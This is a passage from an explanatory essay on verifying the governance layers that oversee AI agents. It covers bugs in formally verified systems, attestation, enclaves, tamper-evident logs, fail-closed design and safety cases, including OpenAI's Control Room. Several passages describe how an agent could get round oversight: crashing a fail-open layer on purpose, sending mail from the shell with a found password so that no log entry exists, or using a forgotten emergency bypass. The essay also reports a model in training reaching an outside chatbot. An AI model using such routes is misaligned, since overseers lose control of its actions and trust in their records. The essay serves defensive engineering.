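| Verdi | The server never runs out of memory for nested function calls | A server that has fallen 500,000 requests behind crashes the one it is catching up from |

Verdi's hidden command works much like the line break in an email's subject that adds a secret recipient. The last bug in the table is unusual because the crash happened in code generated from verified code. The function computed the right list, but the proof didn't cover how much memory that would take.

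Nine of the eleven bugs made a server crash or hang. If a governance layer crashes, the mail tool sends nothing as long as it waits for an "allow". But if the surrounding program treats a missing reply as permission, the crash removes the check, and an agent that knows which request causes the crash can choose when to remove it.

Verdi's developers fixed two of the bugs during the study and confirmed the other six. One of the fixes only improved the error handling, and a server still couldn't send a large update. Chapar's developers replied that their guarantee holds if the network behaves as their model says. They suggested several ways to make that true, such as replacing the network protocol or having servers acknowledge each update. Their reply is logically correct, but anyone who had installed Chapar as it was could still have lost updates.

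### Compilers and proof tools

A proof about source code doesn't cover mistakes a compiler makes when translating that code for the processor. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) measured how common such mistakes were. They wrote Csmith, which generates random C programs that each have only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared their outputs. If one version's output differed from the majority, the compiler that produced it probably had a bug.

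Over three years, researchers reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. The compilers included CompCert, which has a machine-checked proof that its translation preserves a program's meaning.

CompCert's faults were in particular places. Six bugs that produced wrong code were in its front end, the part that first processes the source text, which the proof did not cover. One of them affected this comparison:

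```
-1 <= (1 && x)
```

The right-hand side is either 0 or 1, so the comparison is always true and should give 1, but CompCert's code gave 0. Two more bugs came from CompCert's formal description of the PowerPC processor, which left out a limit on the size of a number inside one instruction. The proof was correct for the processor as described, but the real processor's instruction had no room for a number that large. The next program in the chain, the assembler, rejected the instruction, so nobody got a wrong result.

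Yang and colleagues found no wrong-code bugs in CompCert's middle section, which rearranges a program to make it faster, but they found such bugs in the middle section of every other compiler they tested. CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to cover more of the front end, partly in response to their reports. By early 2011, the version of CompCert under development was the only compiler in which Csmith could find no wrong-code bugs, after about six years of processor time. The clean result for the middle section is more convincing because they designed Csmith mainly to test that section. But Csmith didn't generate programs that used text strings, fractional numbers or recursion, so the result is little evidence that CompCert compiles such programs correctly.

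Proof tools can fail as well. The remaining three bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found were in the tools around IronFleet's verifier. The script that ran the verifier read only the first message in its output. When the prover crashed, the crash was reported in a later message, so the script reported success, even for a program with a false assertion. The released package could trigger this on its own, because it combined a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries and the prover couldn't start. The third bug made the verifier report success when someone interrupted it.

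All three faults arose because the tools treated the absence of an error as a proof, not because of mistakes in reasoning. This is the opposite of Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of refusal by default. The developers fixed all three. A company can guard against similar faults by giving its tools a false theorem before each release and checking that they reject it. In *Testing Dafny (Experience Paper)*, Irfan, Porncharoenwase and colleagues describe a framework they built to find deeper faults in Dafny, IronFleet's verifier. It tests Dafny on generated programs, as Csmith does for compilers.

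A more recent case concerns Lean, which both Tether's monitor and Agenra's core depend on. AI agents had written lean-zip, a file-compression program, along with a proof that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original, for any file under a gigabyte. In April 2026, kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reported that a Claude agent had spent a night trying to break the program with more than 105 million generated inputs. The agent found no memory faults in the verified code. It did find a way to crash the archive reader, which had no proofs, because the reader requested as much memory as a file specified without checking that figure against the file's real size.

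The agent also found a fault in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24. Computers store such numbers in 64 bits, so the largest possible n makes the sum wrap around:

```
n = 2^64 - 1
n + 24 = 2^64 + 23, which the computer stores as 23
```

The runtime then reserved 23 bytes and let the program read far more data into them. A 156-byte file was enough to trigger this. The fault was in every version of Lean 4 at the time, and a fix was awaiting approval. It could affect a governance layer only if a request could make the layer try to allocate such an enormous block of memory. But no theorem written in Lean would have revealed the fault, because all such theorems assume the runtime is correct.

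### What seL4's proof assumes

The layer runs on an operating system and hardware. The most thoroughly verified kernel is probably seL4, a small kernel. Its developers proved that its C code does what its specification requires, which rules out whole classes of common faults in that code, such as writing past the end of a block of memory. The seL4 project notes that not every property has been proved for every platform, and that users may expect behaviour that none of the proved properties covers.

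The project also publishes a list of its assumptions. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the proof depends on the following:

- The kernel's assembly code is correct. On ARM processors this is about 340 lines, mostly for entering and leaving the kernel.
- About 1,200 lines of start-up code load the kernel properly and put it in the right initial state.
- The hardware works as the model describes, nobody has tampered with it, and the kernel manages the processor's caches correctly.
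- No device overwrites the kernel. Some devices, such as many network cards, can write to memory without going through the processor, so their drivers need proofs of their own.
- For the proof that secrets don't leak, the model includes every channel that could carry them. The developers know that this is false, because the proof doesn't cover timing.

Further proofs can shorten this list of assumptions. The compiler used to be on it, but for some types of processor, an automatic tool now proves that the compiled kernel matches the C code, provided the kernel is built with the right settings. The developers also proved an earlier version of the start-up code correct.

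The list is unlikely to omit a piece of the kernel's C code. A developer explained on the project's forum, in *Which code is verified?*, that the main proof fails unless every function the kernel calls has either a proof or an explicit assumption. Virtual memory, which keeps programs out of each other's data, is a partial exception. The developers worked out by hand which conditions make the kernel's own use of memory behave normally. They proved that those conditions hold, but the proof tool can't check whether they missed any.

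Some assumptions about hardware will always remain. If a cosmic ray flips one bit in memory and turns q from 0 back to 1, the layer will allow a second send, and neither a proof nor an earlier test can prevent that. The seL4 developers consider a fault in the proof checker much less likely than one of the listed assumptions failing.

Most governance layers run on Linux or another large system that has no comparable proof, so they must trust the whole kernel rather than only the few pieces on seL4's list.

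### Proof as a guide to testing

The seL4 developers don't regard their assumptions as a weakness, because they think an exact list lets people decide whether to trust a system by examining a few small, specific pieces instead of reading many thousands of lines of code.

The bug studies support the proofs. Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for errors in the protocols that keep the servers in agreement in the three verified systems, and found none. By comparison, a one-year sample of bug reports for four widely used systems without proofs contained 12 protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. The 16 bugs they did find in the verified systems were in parts that were typically only a few hundred lines long. They then wrote tests for those parts that duplicated network packets, interrupted disk writes and simulated operating system errors, and these tests detected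 13 of the 16 bugs.

They attribute the clean result to redundancy. One mistake is enough to cause a failure in ordinary code, but a mistake in verified code survives only if the specification or the proof tool contains a matching mistake.

In *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, Jones (2017) objected to the comparison with unverified systems and argued that the fair question is which technique produces the most reliable software for the same resources. Neither study answers this, and Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing the bug counts because the systems without proofs had many more features and users. A team that spent the same effort on testing and review might also have produced a protocol with no bugs that anyone could find in eight months, but its tests would not have given it a list of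 where the remaining faults could be.

That list helps more when the parts on it are small. Agenra's Python code has a fairly narrow job, so a tester could concentrate on whether it passes requests and verdicts on faithfully. Tether's Isolate component has to interpret whatever any Linux program does, so knowing that the fault must be there, or in another unproved part, still leaves a lot to search.

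### Cedar's model and its production code

Sometimes the program a company wants to run isn't the one it can easily prove things about. Amazon Web Services (AWS) had this problem with Cedar, a language for writing rules about who may do what in an application. Cedar's production code is in Rust, a language suited to fast programs. *How We Built Cedar* describes how its developers combined proofs with random testing:

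1. They write a model of each core component in Lean. The model is a complete program that people can run, but its purpose is to be easy to read rather than fast.
2. They prove properties of the model, and Lean checks the proofs.
3. They write the Rust version separately.
4. A program generates random inputs and runs both versions on each one. If the outputs differ, at least one version is wrong. This is differential random testing, the method Csmith uses for compilers.
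5. For parts of the Rust code that have no model, they use property-based testing.

While writing the proofs, the developers found and fixed four soundness bugs in Cedar's validator, which checks policies before anyone uses them and is supposed to reject those that could cause errors. These bugs could let the validator accept a policy it should have rejected. The developers then compared the production code with the model and tested the code's properties, which exposed subtle mistakes that code reviews and ordinary tests had missed. The proofs couldn't have found those mistakes because they cover the model, not the production code.

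The method depends on the model being small and fast. According to Lean, Cedar's models are about a tenth the size of the production code and take about 5 microseconds per test. *Your Code Has Bugs. Lean4 Has Proofs* (Pant, 2026) reports about 100 million random comparisons every night. At 5 microseconds each, the model's share would take one processor a little over eight minutes.

Tether's monitor runs the same Lean definitions that its theorems are about, so it does not need such a comparison, although a faster Rust version would.

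Agreement between two versions is weaker evidence than a proof about the production code, because 100 million random inputs may not include the one an attacker finds. The two versions can also share a mistake. Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong output, but a model and a production version written for the same project are related. If the office's programmers took "at most one send" to mean one successful delivery, both versions would allow another attempt after a lost reply, and the nightly comparison would still pass.

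## How can anyone check that the layer now running is the one that was tested?

Cedar's developers compare their two versions every night, but a company that installs Cedar runs one particular file on its own server. Tests and proofs apply only to the version that somebody tested or proved. The integrity assumption has to hold for that file, including after every update and repair. It could fail if an administrator installs last month's build by mistake, or if a coding agent has changed the layer's source since the last review.

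Evidence that the running layer is the tested one has to come from something the layer can't control, because an altered layer can report any version number. Attestation gets this evidence from the hardware.

### Attestation, step by step

The company first computes the hash of the exact file that passed the tests, to have a value to compare with. If it tests one build and installs another, the hashes may differ even when the source code is the same, because compilers often include details such as the build time. Some projects therefore set up their builds so that anyone who compiles the source gets an identical file.

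Suppose the office's layer runs on a server with a security chip. The chip has a register that software can't set directly. Software can only extend it, which replaces the old value with a hash of that value and a new measurement:

```
new = H(old, measurement)
```

A measurement is the hash of one component. The check then goes as follows:

1. When the server starts, the register is at zero. A small piece of start-up code hashes the boot loader, extends the register with the result, and only then runs the boot loader.
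2. The boot loader does the same with the operating system's kernel, and the kernel does the same with the governance layer.
3. A verifier, which is a program on another machine, sends the server a random number that it has never used before. This number is the challenge.
4. The chip signs the register's value together with the challenge, using a key that never leaves the chip. A certificate from the manufacturer shows that the key belongs to a genuine chip.
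5. The verifier checks the signature, the certificate and the challenge, and compares the register with the expected value. If everything matches, it releases the mail server's password to the layer.

Because the kernel is hashed before it is loaded, a malicious kernel's hash is already in the register when it starts running. From then on, the kernel can only extend the register further. To get back to the expected value, it would need a measurement that produces that value, and nobody knows how to find one for a good hash function. The fresh challenge stops an attacker from replaying an answer that the server gave before the attack.

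An altered layer can't send mail without the password, but it could continue if a mismatch only raised an alarm. The password also has to reach the right machine, since a compromised server could forward the challenge to an honest server and return that server's answer. The layer therefore creates a new key pair at start-up, and the signed report covers the public key. The verifier encrypts the password with that key, so only the layer that produced the report can read it.

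### What a match proves

A match proves that the server loaded the expected components in the expected order, but it is no evidence that they are correct. If the mail filter accepts lookalike domains, every server that runs it will still pass. The check also doesn't cover the first start-up code, because nothing runs before it to measure it.

The register records what the server loaded at start-up, so it doesn't reflect later damage. If a malformed request exploits a bug an hour later and overwrites part of the layer's memory, the register's value stays the same, and a second challenge gets the same response as the first. Regular restarts help a little because they clear a compromise that exists only in memory.

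The check also misses changes to anything that isn't measured. If the list of company domains is in a separate file, someone can edit that file without changing the register. The layer could measure the list too, but then every new domain would change the expected value. It is usually easier to have the measured layer accept only policy files with a valid signature and a version number no lower than the last one.

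If the company installs a new version before giving the verifier the new expected value, the verifier withholds the password and the office's mail stops. If the company never withdraws the old value, an attacker can reinstall an old version with a known bug and still pass the check.

### Enclaves

In this example the company still has to trust the whole kernel. It can avoid that with a hardware enclave, an area of memory that the processor encrypts and that even the kernel can't read or change. The processor measures the enclave's initial contents and signs a report, much as the security chip does.

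If the layer and the mail tool's sending code run in an enclave, the verifier can release the password to the enclave alone. A compromised kernel then can't use the password or change a verdict, so the host operating system is no longer in the TCB for the mail rule. Some processors protect an entire virtual machine instead. In that case, the virtual machine's own kernel stays in the TCB and only the host's software leaves it.

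In exchange, the company depends more on the chip maker, because it now also relies on the memory encryption, on the firmware that manages enclaves, and on the maker to keep its signing keys secret and certify only genuine chips. Since 2025, researchers have published attacks that defeat the enclaves of several current server processors by tapping the connection to memory. Intel and AMD say these products do not protect against such physical attacks, so a company that relies on an enclave also has to trust everyone who can physically reach the machine.

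The host operating system can still stop the enclave at any time, and it carries all data in and out. If the layer signs its saved state, the host can't forge that state, but it can supply an older copy. Under the at-most-one-send rule, that copy may show the one send as unused after the agent has used it. The layer therefore needs a counter that the host can't turn back, such as one on another server.

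An enclave also controls only effects that require something inside it. The kernel still runs the agent's shell commands, so the enclave can't stop one that deletes the company's files.

### Checking a run from its record

Rhodes and Kang (2026) point out in *Proof of Execution* that an attested enclave can still take an unauthorised sequence of actions. Their company, AlphaBitCore, built a prototype that looks for evidence in the record of each run instead of in the attestation.

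A run starts with a contract, which fixes whom the agent works for, what it may do, which policy applies and for how long. A gateway plays the part of the governance layer and signs each verdict. An effector carries out the approved actions. A recorder signs every event and adds the hash of the previous event, so that nobody can quietly alter an earlier entry. A validator then applies five checks to the record. Rhodes and Kang list six classes of threat, which correspond roughly to the checks:

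| Threat | What the validator checks |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised execution | The run begins with a signed approval under a contract that is valid and not revoked |
| Gateway bypass | Every recorded effect has an earlier signed "allow" that covers it |
| An effect after a denial | No recorded effect follows from a "deny" |
| Altered or invented entries | The hashes and the recorder's signatures match |
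| A record that can't reproduce the run | The stored inputs, seeds and versions match those in the entries |
| A leaked credential, or an effect with no entry | Nothing |

The last threat has no check because a validator can examine only the entries it receives. In the paper's example, an agent that looks up share prices tries to place an order, which the gateway denies. The third check fails if the record shows a trade after the denial, but all five checks pass if the trade left no entry.

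Rhodes and Kang make an explicit allowance for this in their main theorem. The chance that an attacker obtains a passing record for a run that broke one of the system's guarantees is at most

```
negligible cryptographic risk + ε_tc + ε_dep + ε_clock
```

Here ε_tc is the probability that an effect is missing from the record, or "trace". ε_dep covers inputs that the run used but nobody declared, and ε_clock covers a recorder clock that runs backwards. The theorem also assumes that nobody has stolen the gateway's or recorder's signing keys. Rhodes and Kang don't estimate the three terms, which depend on how a company manages its credentials, software and clocks. A company would have to measure them to get an actual probability from the formula.

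They also show how to make missing log entries unlikely. Only the effector may hold credentials that can cause lasting effects, and it must obtain a signed acknowledgement from the recorder before each effect. Every effect within the declared boundary then has an entry that predates it. A company can check whether the log is complete by testing which components hold these credentials, as with He and Yu's broker. The log can still contain an entry for an effect that never happened if there is a crash just after the acknowledgement.

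Rhodes and Kang tested the validator on injected gateway bypasses and altered records, with 10,000 trials of each. It rejected them all and didn't reject any unmodified record. But it caught the bypasses because the record contained effects with no valid approval. A bypass that left no entry would have passed, and the tests didn't include any. Rhodes and Kang say the figures confirm the mechanism, not a security property. Recording added about 2.7 milliseconds per run on a single machine.

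### Receipts that anyone can replay

*Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) presents a design called AgentBound, which produces a signed receipt for every verdict. AgentBound checks each action against three sets of rules: the permissions the agent has received, the owner's rules for its behaviour, and the receiving site's description of what the action does. Each check produces a verdict of permit, review or deny, and the strictest verdict applies. In one example, an advertising agent tries to launch a campaign. Its permissions allow the launch, but version 3 of the owner's rules requires a review, so the receipt records "review" and an obligation to get human approval.

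The agent signs the receipt first, and the AgentBound service then signs the whole receipt, including the agent's signature. Neither can later change the receipt without detection. An auditor who has the receipt, the public keys and the old versions of the rules can recompute the verdict and compare it with the original.

Attestation can't give this evidence about the decision assumption. If the office's layer returned "allow" because a lookup was slow, the recomputed verdict would be "reject" and the auditor would notice. The receipt also includes a hash of the owner's rules, which shows whether an old policy was still in force after an update. For agents that run on a schedule, the service fetches the current rules before every run and ties that run's short-lived credential to them.

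Recomputing doesn't test the translation assumption. The auditor starts from the same description of the action that the layer judged, so if that description omitted a hidden recipient, the second verdict will also be "allow". Kaul and colleagues have published no test results yet. They also state that an agent is outside AgentBound's boundary if it can act on outside systems without going through AgentBound.

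### An intact log with something missing

Suppose the office's log holds three entries from one morning, each with the hash of the entry before it:

```
1   09:00   message to Priya            allow    H(start)
2   09:10   message to the consultant   reject   H(entry 1)
3   09:20   message to Priya            allow    H(entry 2)
```

At 09:15 the agent finds a copy of the mail password and sends the figures to the consultant from the shell. An auditor checks the log that evening, and every hash and signature is correct. If someone had deleted entry 2, the hash in entry 3 would no longer match. The message at 09:15 never had an entry, so the chain has nothing that could fail to match. (PunkGo's log has the same limitation for agents that submit nothing.)

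The end of the log is also vulnerable. If someone removes entry 3, the first two entries still form a valid chain, so an auditor can detect the loss only by comparing the log with a copy of the latest hash stored elsewhere.

As in a test of blocking, the auditor needs a record that doesn't come from the layer. For example, a mail server's list might show three deliveries on a morning when the layer's log contains only two approvals. This comparison is harder for effects such as web requests, because the receiving machine belongs to someone else, who may not keep a record or may not want to share it.

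### When the layer gives no answer

A real layer may crash or take too long to return a verdict. The system fails open if the action goes ahead anyway, and fails closed if it doesn't. Only failing closed is compatible with the mediation assumption, since an action that runs without a verdict has effectively bypassed the layer.

The program must also ignore any verdict that arrives after the timeout. Suppose it waits two seconds, treats the silence as a rejection and notifies the agent, which proposes the message again. If the program then acts on a late "allow" for the first proposal, two messages may go out. A layer that restarts after a crash must recover its stored state, or the agent gets a fresh quota with each crash.

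OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a large system that fails closed. Control Room tracks the jobs in which OpenAI's researchers run models and can stop any of them. According to Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, each job has an identifier, and before producing output, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. If Control Room is unavailable, the software refuses all requests. OpenAI put the check in this software because it has few, uniform paths, whereas researchers constantly change the code of individual jobs. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* adds that OpenAI applied the fail-closed mode to research on its most advanced models first and continually checks for models running outside the system.

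A stop can take up to 35 seconds because the software reuses recent permissions instead of checking each time, a shortcut that Saltzer and Schroeder advised designers to treat with suspicion. The model can keep running during that delay, which OpenAI says it is working to eliminate. Stopping the model's output also doesn't undo anything it has already done.

The September incident in which a model in training reached an outside chatbot shows why an automatic stop matters. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert and a reviewer acknowledged it, but the run continued until somebody shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. OpenAI said the failure to stop automatically had caused "confusion around whether it should have been stopped".

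If a layer fails closed, agents that depend on it can't act while it is down. At 99.9% availability, that is nearly nine hours a year. If every action also needs a recorder and a credential service that are equally reliable and fail independently, the total rises to about 26 hours. An outage can also block a useful action, such as cancelling a mistaken order. Staff then have a reason to set up an emergency way around the layer, and if they forget to remove it, the agent may find it.

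False alarms cause more interruptions when a system also stops on suspicion. In August 2026, OpenAI's staff had to pause an activity if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the model use it covered. Stricter isolation also delayed research, and many jobs stayed paused until engineers moved them to more secure systems.

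### The safety case

By this point the office has test results, a proof, attestation reports, receipts and a rule for outages. It can organize this material in a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases.

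For the office's layer, the top claim would be that no rejected message reaches an outside address. The short induction proof connects this claim to the five assumptions, and the safety case then has to support each of them:

| Assumption | Evidence the office could give | What would make the evidence out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Mediation | Attempts to reach the mail server from the agent's account by every known route | A new tool, credential or network connection |
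| Integrity | Attestation at start-up; signed policy files | An update, or a newly discovered flaw in the processor |
| Translation | Generated messages, compared with the mail server's own record | A new version of the mail tool |
| Decision | A proof about the verdict code; recomputed receipts | A change to the code, the compiler or the policy |
| Binding | Tests with edited drafts, retries and crashes | A change to how the layer queues messages |

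The last column matters because an argument that was sound in March may no longer describe the system running in June. Writing the table can also reveal an assumption with no evidence beside it, a gap that is easy to miss in a long collection of test reports. A safety case can still be wrong, and the people who write it usually want the system to run.

OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* in September 2026, a few days after it paused training of its most capable models. In it, OpenAI argues that structured safety documentation "should be required" before anyone continues a frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its behaviour. OpenAI calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and accepts that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability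 brings unplanned complexity.

OpenAI's training safety guidelines try to counter the bias of people arguing for their own training run. According to a Chinese news report, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜, someone from another team must write a dissenting report that looks for holes in the argument, and the training team must answer it. Senior leaders then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. If a new flaw might invalidate the case, OpenAI must start a plan to pause every affected run.

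The guidelines also require an automatic pause when nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. That rule alone might not have stopped the September run, since a reviewer had acknowledged the alert. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* mentions write-once storage for records, and notes that the guidelines cover training but not the deployment of finished models.

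The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, was unsure that the measures would be enough but thought they would be far ahead of current practice if fully implemented. Raj reports that by November, OpenAI required an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledged that the company's new requirements were slowing model releases.

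OpenAI also signed agreements that month with four outside assessors, whose work is meant to complement its safety cases. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine, for example, whether OpenAI's monitoring could detect a model reasoning about how to subvert its safeguards. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but objected that they would not get the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged. Apollo can publish unfavourable findings, but OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.
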